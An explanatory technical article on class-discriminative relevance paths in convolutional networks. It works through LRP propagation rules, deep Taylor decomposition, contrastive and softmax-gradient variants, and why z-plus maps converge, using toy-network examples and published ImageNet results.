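# Class-discriminative relevance paths in convolutional neural networks

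## How relevance is traced through a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. A relevance path is a chain of connected neurons, or a set of such chains, that carries much of the network's score for one class from the pixels to the output. To find these paths, researchers start with the score of a class, split it among the neurons that produced it, and repeat the split layer by layer back to the image. The resulting trace is class-discriminative if it changes with the class being explained and marks what supports that class rather than others. Much of this work uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules for this backward split, introduced in 2015. Most of the experiments that turned LRP traces, or similar ones, into paths followed between 2018 and 2022.

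Paths are of interest partly because they could help detect attacks on a network. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network. The network works normally until a trigger pattern, such as a small sticker, appears in the image, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. If the network assigns a manipulated image to a class through a different path from the one it uses for ordinary images of that class, a detector could compare the paths. Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random manipulated input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

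### From pixels to class scores

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one by zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional layer a neuron sees only a small window of the layer below, three positions by three for instance, and the neurons at all positions use the same set of weights, the filter. One filter therefore produces a whole grid of activations, a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs in the image. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel, and a layer may have several hundred channels. (Strictly, a neuron is one position in one feature map. Many path methods treat a whole channel as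 one unit, which matters when one compares the sizes of their paths.)

Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the feature maps. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and average pooling takes the mean. The network usually ends with a few fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. The last of these layers produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that sum to one and can be treated as probabilities.

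LRP normally starts from a class's score before the softmax, as it did in the study *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*. In his *Tutorial* (2016, last updated 2019), a worked implementation of LRP, Montavon ran a photograph of a castle through VGG-16, a 16-layer network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores before the softmax were 11.0 for castle, 9.5 for church, 9.4 for monastery and, further down, 7.1 for both street sign and traffic light, since the photograph also contains a traffic sign. The probability of "castle" goes up when the score for "church" goes down, so a trace that starts from the probability mixes evidence for castle with evidence against other classes.

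### Splitting a score among the inputs

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so input $x_i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$. LRP extends this to deep networks by treating each neuron as a linear model at the activations it has for the given image.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its score, $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then hands its relevance $R_j$ down to its inputs in portions that they called messages, written $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ for the portion that goes from $j$ to its input $i$. The messages out of a neuron must sum to its relevance, and the relevance of a neuron is the sum of the messages that reach it from above. It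 follows that every layer has the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R_p$$

This is the conservation property. It is weaker than it sounds, because it fixes only the total relevance, while the choice of rule determines how that total is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues constructed a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance but makes no sense, because it gives every input the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that are evidence against it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, added two cruder rules that also conserve relevance perfectly, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel.

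The basic rule, now usually called LRP-0 or the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to what each input fed into the neuron during classification. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ above, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for its contribution, and $z_j$ for the sum of all contributions to $j$, bias included. Then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

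A silent neuron has $a_i = 0$, so it receives no relevance, regardless of its weights. The activation function needs no rule because relevance passes through it unchanged. The bias takes a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of neuron $j$'s relevance. Unless that fraction is redistributed, the total relevance in the layer below differs slightly from the total in the layer above, so in practice relevance is often conserved only approximately.

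The trouble with the basic rule is its denominator. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and two inputs, one contributing +4 and the other −3. The sum is 1, so the rule assigns relevance of 40 and −30. The total is right, but two large numbers of opposite sign now travel down the network because the contributions nearly cancelled. Most of the other rules are ways of taming this. Montavon's *Tutorial* writes several of them as one formula,

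$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i \, \rho(w_{ij})}{\epsilon + \sum_k a_k \, \rho(w_{kj})} R_j$$

where $\rho$ is some transformation of the weights, $\epsilon$ is a small number, and the sum in the denominator counts the bias as one more input. With $\rho(w) = w$ and $\epsilon = 0$ this is the basic rule. The epsilon rule, from the 2015 paper, keeps the weights and adds an $\epsilon$ with the same sign as the denominator, so that the denominator can't vanish; the price is that the stabiliser absorbs some relevance, and all of it if $\epsilon$ is very large. The gamma rule, a later addition, uses $\rho(w) = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, which boosts positive weights. The z-plus rule goes all the way and uses only the positive weights, $\rho(w) = \max(0, w)$.

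The alpha-beta rule, also from 2015, doesn't fit the formula, because it has two denominators. It shares out relevance separately among the positive contributions and among the negative ones and then mixes the two results:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. A common setting is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$. (Some papers write $\beta$ as a positive number with a minus in front.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule becomes z-plus if the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) restates the known result that the gamma rule's shares approach those of z-plus as $\gamma$ grows without limit. For the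 neuron with relevance 10, contributions of +4 and −3, and no bias, the rules give the following.

| Rule | How it forms the shares | To the +4 input | To the −3 input | Total passed down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (LRP-0) | contribution divided by the sum | 40 | −30 | 10 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | the same, with ε added to the divisor | 20 | −15 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | positive and negative parts separately | 20 | −10 | 10 |
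| Gamma, γ = 1 | positive contributions doubled first | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| Z-plus | positive contributions only | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Depending on the propagation rule, a neuron with a given relevance value can therefore pass anywhere from 10 to 40 of it down the same connection. Any path built on LRP also depends on the choice of rule.

A convolution is a linear layer in which most of the weights are zero and the rest repeat from position to position, so the same LRP formulas apply. In code, LRP runs the layer forward with the transformed weights, divides the relevance from the layer above by the result, runs the quotient backwards through the same weights, and multiplies by the activations. The backward step is a gradient computation that standard software already provides, and the network does not need to be retrained.

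There is less agreement on how to trace relevance through max-pooling. Bach and colleagues treated it as the limit of a family of generalised averages, where all the relevance of a pooled value goes to the largest entry in the block. Montavon's *Tutorial* treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass. For a block with activations 5, 3, 2 and 0 and a pooled relevance of 10, the first treatment passes down 10, 0, 0 and 0, while the second, with the basic rule, passes down 5, 3, 2 and 0. The second treatment blurs a heatmap only slightly, but it continues a path through three positions instead of one.

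The pixel layer gets a rule of its own, because pixels differ from activations. After the usual normalisation they can be negative, and a pixel whose value happens to be zero would get no relevance from the basic rule even if the network depends on its being dark. The pixel rule, written $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}} R_j, \qquad q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

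For a positive weight the numerator is $(x_i - l_i) w_{ij}$, and for a negative one it is $(x_i - h_i) w_{ij}$. Both equal the pixel's distance from the value that would lower the neuron's activation most, times the weight's absolute value, so the numerator is never negative. The flat rule is a coarser alternative that divides a neuron's relevance equally among all the inputs in its window.

### What deep Taylor decomposition adds

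The original rules were largely heuristic. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed later in 2015, derives some of them from a first-order Taylor expansion. This expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus slope times distance. If the reference point is a root, meaning an image with a class score of zero, the value term vanishes and the score becomes a sum with one term per pixel. Each term is that pixel's relevance.

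Doing this for a whole network at once works badly, because finding a root means solving an optimisation problem for every image, and the nearest root may look so much like the original that the decomposition explains very little. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. If the relevance of a neuron equals its activation, $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, and all inputs are non-negative, one can find a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same factor, until the activation reaches zero. In the example above, with contributions +4 and −3, the activation is 1 and reaches zero when the first contribution has shrunk from 4 to 3. The positive input therefore receives the whole activation of 1, and the other input receives nothing. In general, this choice of root yields exactly the z-plus rule. Other assumptions about the permitted inputs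 yield other rules. Inputs bounded between $l_i$ and $h_i$ give the pixel rule, and unrestricted inputs give a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

For a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and biases that are zero or negative, Montavon and colleagues proved that these rules conserve relevance and never produce a negative value. They also checked this on pairs of handwritten digits, where a nearest-root expansion of the whole function lost a large part of the relevance and the layered version kept it. In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden neuron isn't known as an explicit function of the activations below it, so the method substitutes a function of the one-layer form, and the justification becomes an approximation. The justification also doesn't extend to the rest of the LRP family. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial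 Attacks* (2021) notes that it covers the alpha-beta rule only for $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. Requiring relevance to be non-negative is also a substantive assumption, since it amounts to saying that nothing in the image counts against the class.

### Why practice mixes the rules

Early users applied one rule to the whole network, and *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems this causes. In a ReLU network, using the basic rule in every layer amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient, and gradients in deep networks are so irregular that the resulting map is noisy. Using the alpha-beta rule in every layer gives clean maps, but they are nearly the same for every class, which is why LRP has been criticized for ignoring the class. Neither rule, applied uniformly, separated a Bernese mountain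 dog from a tiger cat well in a picture containing both.

As a remedy, users gradually adopted a composite, with the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, and the flat or pixel rule at the input. Montavon's *Tutorial* has a variant for VGG-16, with the basic rule at the top, epsilon in the middle, gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower layers, and the pixel rule at the input. This arrangement makes some sense. Negative contributions near the output are worth keeping because they help separate one class from another, while the many near-cancellations in lower layers mostly add noise.

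Until 2019, the case for the composite rested on people looking at heatmaps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the hand-drawn box around the object. They ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and a smaller network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 images from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. The composites located objects and distinguished classes better than uniform rules did. The measure assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. The team tested this by covering one or the other with average colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more. The measure is therefore reasonable on average, but it can't show that relevance outside the box is wrong for any single image, because the network may well use the background there.

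Mixed rules require choosing which rule to use in each layer and what value to give $\epsilon$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) object to this in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and propose a variant without these settings. The basic rule divides a contribution by the sum of all contributions, while theirs multiplies the contribution by the relevance above and divides only by the neuron's number of inputs. That number can't be close to zero, so relevance doesn't explode as it does in the +4 and −3 example. Division by small values remains only in the skip connections of residual networks (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The variant conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor. This factor is harmless when ranking pixels or neurons within one image, but it matters for a method that identifies which neurons together hold, say, 80% of the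 score.

### Neurons, connections and whole paths

A network small enough to work by hand shows three quantities that the literature on paths does not always keep apart. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, with no biases:

- inputs: x1 = 2, x2 = 1, x3 = 1
- hidden neurons: h1 = x1 + x2 = 3 and h2 = x2 + 2·x3 = 3
- class scores: A = 3·h1 + h2 = 12 and B = h1 + h2 = 6

The network predicts A, to which a softmax would assign a probability of about 99.75%. The explanation starts with A's score of 12. Of this, h1 contributed 3·3 = 9 and h2 contributed 3, so their relevances are 9 and 3, even though the two neurons are equally active. Neuron h1 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes two thirds of its relevance (6) to x1 and one third (3) to x2. Neuron h2 received 1 from x2 and 2 from x3, so it passes one third of its relevance (1) to x2 and two thirds (2) to x3. The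 input relevances are therefore 6 for x1, 3 + 1 = 4 for x2, and 2 for x3, which sum to 12. Because all the weights are positive, the basic, gamma and z-plus rules give the same result.

The relevance of a neuron is the total that arrives at it; x2 has 4. The relevance of a connection is a single message, such as the 3 that h1 passes to x2 or the 1 that h2 passes to it. The relevance of a path belongs to a whole chain from input to output, and it equals the output score times the shares along the way:

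| Path | Calculation | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 – h1 – A | 12 × 9/12 × 2/3 | 6 |
| x2 – h1 – A | 12 × 9/12 × 1/3 | 3 |
| x2 – h2 – A | 12 × 3/12 × 1/3 | 1 |
| x3 – h2 – A | 12 × 3/12 × 2/3 | 2 |

These four also sum to 12. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, write path relevance in this form and point out that ordinary LRP computes a neuron's relevance by summing the relevance of all paths through it. In a network with only one hidden layer, each connection at the bottom corresponds to a single path, since each hidden neuron has only one connection up to A. With more layers, a connection between two hidden neurons belongs to many paths.

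When some weights are negative, summing relevance over paths can hide active paths. Suppose the network is changed so that h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2, and the output is h1 − h2. For non-negative inputs the output always equals x1, so x2 has no effect. With x1 = x2 = 1, the basic rule gives h1 relevance 2 and h2 relevance −1, so x2 receives +1 along one path and −1 along the other. Its total of zero is correct but doesn't show that two paths are active. The z-plus rule ignores the negative connection and sends all the relevance through h1, which divides it equally, so x2 gets half the relevance for an output it can't change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as a general limitation of LRP that an input with no effect on the function can still receive relevance under certain rules. A neuron's high relevance describes how a rule divides up the score, and testing whether the score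 would fall without the neuron requires removing it.

Cancelling paths also occur in trained networks. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measures paths with a gradient-based method rather than LRP. The method multiplies the derivatives along a path and accumulates the product as the input moves from a blank baseline to the actual image. In a fully connected digit classifier, the paper examines one first-layer neuron that was highly active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. Many of the 16,384 paths from that neuron to the output were strong, but the positive and negative contributions cancelled. These contributions were about as large as in the cases where the same neuron had a big net effect on other digits. Liu and colleagues selected this neuron partly because its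 contribution correlated only weakly with its activity, so the finding shows that such cancellation happens, but not how common it is. It is still a reason to be careful about dropping a neuron from a path because its net relevance is small.

### Too many paths to list

When every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the number of paths to one output is the product of the widths of the layers before it. The toy network has four paths instead of 3 × 2 = 6 because two connections are missing. The small digit network in Montavon's *Tutorial*, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, has about 23.5 million. Liu and colleagues count roughly 10^28 for 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 neurons. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers of 64 to 512 channels and two hidden fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. Even if each channel counts as a single unit, there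 are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, paths through the hidden layers to each class.

There are too many paths to score them all, so the usual approach is to select neurons layer by layer, which requires only one number per neuron. *NPC* (2022), a method for testing neural networks, sorts the neurons in each layer by relevance and keeps the top ones, with a parameter $\alpha$ that controls how many. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the smallest set in each layer whose summed relevance exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. Both call the result a path, though it is a sequence of sets. In the toy network with $\alpha = 0.7$, the second method must keep more than 8.4 of the 12 units of relevance in each layer. It selects h1 in the hidden layer, with 9 units, and x1 and x2 in the input layer, with 10 in total. But the chains through the selected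 neurons carry only 9 units, because one unit of x2's relevance arrives through h2, which the method left out. In a deep network such gaps can accumulate, and the most relevant neurons in one layer may not be the ones that feed the most relevant neurons in the next.

Exact search for the strongest paths is also possible, though most of the path literature predates it. Because a path's relevance is a product, the best continuation from a neuron doesn't depend on how the path reached it. Xiong and colleagues therefore pass a single running maximum from layer to layer, and they find the K strongest paths, by absolute relevance, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Liu and colleagues can't do this because their measure averages over many points between baseline and image. Their algorithm instead computes an upper bound for every unfinished path and always extends the most promising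 one. It has no comparable guarantee on running time, but in their tests the time grew linearly with the number of paths requested, and the algorithm handled the network with 10^28 paths on a laptop. The number of paths is therefore no longer a reason to select layer by layer. But sets of neurons are still much easier to compare between two images, and even the strongest few thousand of 10^38 paths may account for very little of the score.

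"Relevance path" refers to several methods, which differ even in how much of the network a path has to cover. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), the user sets both the number of layers and the maximum number of units per layer, and a path may consist of a few units near the top. "Critical path" is the safer general term for any set of neurons or connections selected as driving a prediction. The cases that follow select theirs in four ways. Propagated-relevance methods run LRP or a relative of it, sometimes only through chosen channels, and keep the neurons or connections with the highest scores. Learned-gate methods attach an adjustable multiplier to each channel and train the multipliers so that as many as possible fall to zero while the prediction stays the same. Optimisation methods search for a small set of neurons that preserves the prediction when the others are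 switched off. Cumulative-contribution methods work back from the output and keep, for each neuron already on the path, the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to a fixed fraction of its value.

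## An image with a zebra and an elephant: making the trace specific to one class

When a photograph contains both a zebra and an elephant, a class-discriminative trace should mark the zebra for the class "zebra" and the elephant for the class "African elephant". Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested whether LRP does this on VGG-16. The two maps were nearly the same, and each marked both animals.

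Gu and colleagues had seen the same thing on ordinary ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the network's top three predictions and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from its top 100. The four maps were almost identical. They used the pixel rule at the input and the z-plus rule everywhere else, so the finding applies to uniform use of z-plus, not to every member of the LRP family.

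### Do masks and switches explain it?

Gu and colleagues argued that the relevance maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" must look alike because of the forward pass. It determines which neurons are silent (the ReLU mask) and which positions win in max-pooling (the pooling switches) before anyone chooses a class to explain. Silent neurons get no relevance, and in their set-up neither do the losing positions, so relevance for both classes can reach only the same neurons.

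Traces for two classes can differ even when the masks and switches are the same, because the weights determine how much relevance goes along each open path. In the small network with inputs x1, x2 and x3, every neuron is active, so the traces for A and B reach exactly the same neurons. But three quarters of A's relevance goes to h1, compared with only half of B's.

There is also direct evidence that the masks and switches don't explain why z-plus traces are so alike. The basic rule uses the same masks and switches, but its maps change with the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical maps. The index was very close to 1 for z-plus and between 0.4 and 0.8 for a group of methods that includes the basic rule.

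Gu and colleagues also considered whether deep Taylor decomposition was at fault because it keeps only first-order terms, but they proved that higher-order terms lead to the same rules. Their remaining objection was that the derivation assumes each neuron's relevance equals its activation, which they argued is true only in the last layer.

### Subtracting the opposite class

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, doesn't depend on their diagnosis. Pixels on strong edges get high relevance whatever the class, but pixels that are specific to the zebra should get more relevance in the zebra's map than in the map of some opposite class. So one computes the ordinary map $R$, computes a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for an artificial "non-zebra" class with the same starting score, and keeps what is left over:

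$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

Gu and colleagues built the opposite class in two ways. CLRP1 spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other output neurons (999 for ImageNet) and propagates from those neurons. CLRP2 keeps the zebra's output neuron but reverses the sign of its weights. Under z-plus, the reversed neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that originally had negative weights to the zebra output.

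The small network has only two classes, so CLRP1 sends A's score of 12 through B. Since h1 and h2 contribute equally to B, each receives 6. Neuron h1 passes 4 to x1 and 2 to x2, and h2 passes 2 to x2 and 4 to x3.

| Input | Relevance for A | A's score sent through B | Difference | Contrastive map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

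Only x1 survives. But x2's zero is the sum of two paths that cancel, which becomes visible if one subtracts before adding up the paths:

| Path | Relevance for A | Through B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 – h1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| x2 – h1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| x2 – h2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x3 – h2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The path from x2 through h1 favours A, but the pixel map doesn't show this. Finding class-specific paths, and not just a class-specific pixel map, requires taking the difference inside the network.

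The example also shows that an input can contribute to A's lead over B and still get zero in the contrastive map. The lead is A − B = 2·h1 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 = 6, of which x1 contributes 4 and x2 contributes 2, yet the map gives x2 zero. This happens because contrastive LRP raises B's score from 6 to 12 before subtracting, so it compares how the two classes divide the same total. Subtracting B's actual trace (2, 2 and 2) would leave 4, 2 and 0, which are the inputs' exact contributions to the lead. Gu and colleagues used equal totals so that the two maps would need no normalisation, because they worried that a single noisy pixel could distort a normalised map.

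CLRP2 needs an output neuron with both positive and negative weights, so suppose A is now 3·h1 − h2, with a score of 6. The z-plus rule sends all 6 units to h1, which passes 4 to x1 and 2 to x2. If the signs of A's weights are reversed, the rule sends the 6 units to h2, which passes 2 to x2 and 4 to x3. The differences for x1, x2 and x3 are 4, 0 and −4, so again only x1 has a positive value. Under the basic rule, the reversal would leave the shares unchanged, because every contribution and their sum would change sign together.

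### An earlier version from 2016

The reversed weights come from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which also illustrates the problem with a zebra and an elephant. Its method, excitation backpropagation, uses a random walk down the network that starts at a class's output neuron. At each neuron, the walk moves to one of the neuron's inputs with a probability proportional to the input's activation times its weight, ignoring negative weights. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. In the hidden layers, this method is the same as the z-plus rule with a starting relevance of 1.

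Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts the walk that starts from the reversed output neuron. The scores are linear in the starting values, so one can subtract just below the output and run the rest of the backward pass once. This also works for CLRP1 in the small network. The difference is 9 − 6 = +3 at h1 and 3 − 6 = −3 at h2, and passing these down gives +2, 0 and −2 at the inputs, as before.

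Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit with a test they called the pointing game, which counts a map as correct if its highest point falls on an object of the named class. On about 40,000 images from MS COCO, many of which contain several kinds of object, the contrastive step raised VGG-16's mean accuracy from 39.5% to 49.6%. On a harder subset, where the object was small and at least one other category was present, the increase was from 32.5% to 44.2%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 27.7% on the full set and 19.4% on the harder subset.

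The contrastive step made results worse in a different task, drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet images. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet's maps, the subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. The subtraction also removes parts of the object that support other classes, so the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part. A path built this way would leave out neurons that the class needs but shares with other classes.

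### What the ImageNet tests measured

Zhang and colleagues could not run LRP on VGG-16 at scale because the available software took about 30 seconds per map. Gu and colleagues wrote a GPU version that took 0.18 seconds, and evaluated contrastive LRP on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

They first made the pointing game harder, because pointing at the centre does surprisingly well on ImageNet. Their version keeps the strongest pixels that together hold a chosen percentage of the map's total, and counts a hit only if all of these pixels lie inside the object's box. Both forms of contrastive LRP were clearly more accurate than plain LRP at every percentage, on AlexNet and on VGG-16. Both also beat the gradient and, in most cases, Guided Backpropagation, which passes gradients backwards and blocks the negative ones at each ReLU. Guided Backpropagation was more accurate only on VGG-16 at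 low percentages.

In the second test, they found the highest point of the map for the correct class, covered a 9 × 9 patch there with average pixel values, and recorded how far the activation of the class's output neuron fell. These are the average drops:

| Map used to place the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
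| CLRP1 (all other classes) | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 (reversed weights) | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

The two contrastive versions improve on LRP by 25 to 29% on AlexNet and by 4 to 5% on VGG-16. On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation beats both by a wider margin than they beat LRP.

Guided Backpropagation does best on the patch test even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Gu and colleagues list it among the methods that mark any recognisable foreground object. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16's last layer leaves its maps identical, although that layer decides between the classes. The patch test thus doesn't require class-specific maps. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that marks the object will do well even if it doesn't distinguish zebras from elephants. The drops therefore show that the highest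 point in a contrastive LRP map falls on pixels that matter somewhat more than those at the highest point in an LRP map. The evidence that contrastive LRP separates classes comes from the images with several objects, which Gu and colleagues judged by eye. They described those maps as always class-discriminative but not always meaningful, and maps for similar classes remained similar.

One further experiment bears more directly on paths, because it traced hidden neurons instead of classes. VGG-16 had classified a photograph full of stuffed animals as "toyshop". Gu and colleagues picked eight active neurons in fc1, the first fully connected layer, where every neuron takes input from the whole image. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight. CLRP2 gave different ones, centred on the lion, the gorilla, the monkey, the elephant's eye, the bird and the panda for six of the neurons, and on the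 tiger for the other two. (CLRP1 isn't available here, since the other neurons in a hidden layer don't add up to an opposite.)

They then covered the patch at the highest point of each neuron's map and recorded the change in all eight activations. A neuron's activation fell sharply when its own patch was covered, often more than the other seven did. Because this test changes the input, it is better evidence than the maps alone. The result comes from one photograph, though Gu and colleagues say that other neurons and patch sizes gave similar results. They also found that many active neurons had the same map, so fc1 contains far fewer distinct patterns than active neurons.

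### Weighting the other classes by their probability

CLRP1 penalises every other class equally, so in the zebra photograph "African elephant" gets 1/999 of the penalty, the same as "banjo". Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida objected in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) that this removes too little of the competing object and can wrongly cancel neurons that support the target.

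Their method, softmax-gradient LRP, changes only the starting values. If the softmax gives the target class $t$ probability $p_t$ and another class $k$ probability $p_k$, then the derivatives of $p_t$ with respect to the scores $z_t$ and $z_k$ are

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_k} = -p_t \, p_k$$

The method uses these derivatives as the relevance of the output neurons, propagates them with the z-plus and pixel rules, and drops negative values at the end. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class as target, the starting values are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. They sum to zero, as in CLRP1, but the more probable non-target class now receives two thirds of the negative relevance instead of half.

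With only two classes, there is only one other class to weight, so the two methods agree up to a scale factor. In the small network, A has a probability of about 0.9975, so softmax-gradient LRP starts from about +0.0025 for A and −0.0025 for B. The resulting map again contains only x1, with a tiny value. In general, the starting value shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. This doesn't matter for a picture, which is rescaled anyway, but a path method with a fixed relevance threshold would find almost nothing in the images the network is most confident about.

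Iwana and colleagues tested VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images by covering a patch of each image, from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 pixels, at the highest point of each method's map. When the maps were made for the correct class, covering the patch located by softmax-gradient LRP lowered that class's probability more than covering the one located by LRP or CLRP1, at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, did slightly better than softmax-gradient LRP for patches of 5 × 5 pixels and larger.

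They recognised that the correct class usually belongs to the most prominent object, so they repeated the test with the network's second most probable class as the target. Softmax-gradient LRP did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than even CLRP1. Covering the highest point of the plain LRP map raised the second class's probability, presumably because that point lay on the main object. This test provides evidence of class specificity that the patch test on correct classes couldn't. It slightly favours softmax-gradient LRP, which starts from the gradient of the same probability that the test measures, but CLRP1 has no such advantage and also did much better than LRP.

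The method does badly when the target fills the image, as in a close-up of an odometer. It also does badly when the target is a minor part of the scene, as with the chocolate sauce on a dessert, because the other classes overwhelm it. Even a successful map may leave out evidence for the target class. In a photograph labelled "spider web", the map omits the spider almost entirely. The network may well treat a spider as evidence for a web, but a contrastive trace would still remove it, because a spider is stronger evidence for the spider classes.

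### Why z-plus traces converge

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that began a more general criticism of such maps. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation ought to change when the weights do. The test replaces the weights with random values, either cumulatively from the last layer down or in one layer at a time, and compares each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. An edge detector also produces plausible outlines, even though it ignores the network. Researchers still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to maps from a newer type of image classifier.

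Sixt and colleagues ran the cumulative version on a wider set of methods. Maps from z-plus, the alpha-beta rule with its usual settings, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation stayed nearly the same, even after several layers had random weights. Sixt and colleagues then gave a mathematical reason for this result.

Each z-plus step multiplies the relevance in one layer by a table of non-negative shares, which has an averaging effect. For example, in a stack of layers with two neurons each, every neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If one class starts with 75% of its relevance on the left-hand neuron and another starts with 25%, the left-hand shares are 55% and 45% after one layer, 51% and 49% after two, and 50.2% and 49.8% after three. The difference shrinks to a fifth at every step, so the two classes soon have nearly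 the same trace.

Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that a long product of tables converges to a matrix of rank one if the tables themselves converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no non-zero entry in the same position. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern, so the class can change only the overall scale of the map, and rescaling for display removes that too. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron sends relevance only into its own small window, so relevance that starts far apart takes many layers to mix.

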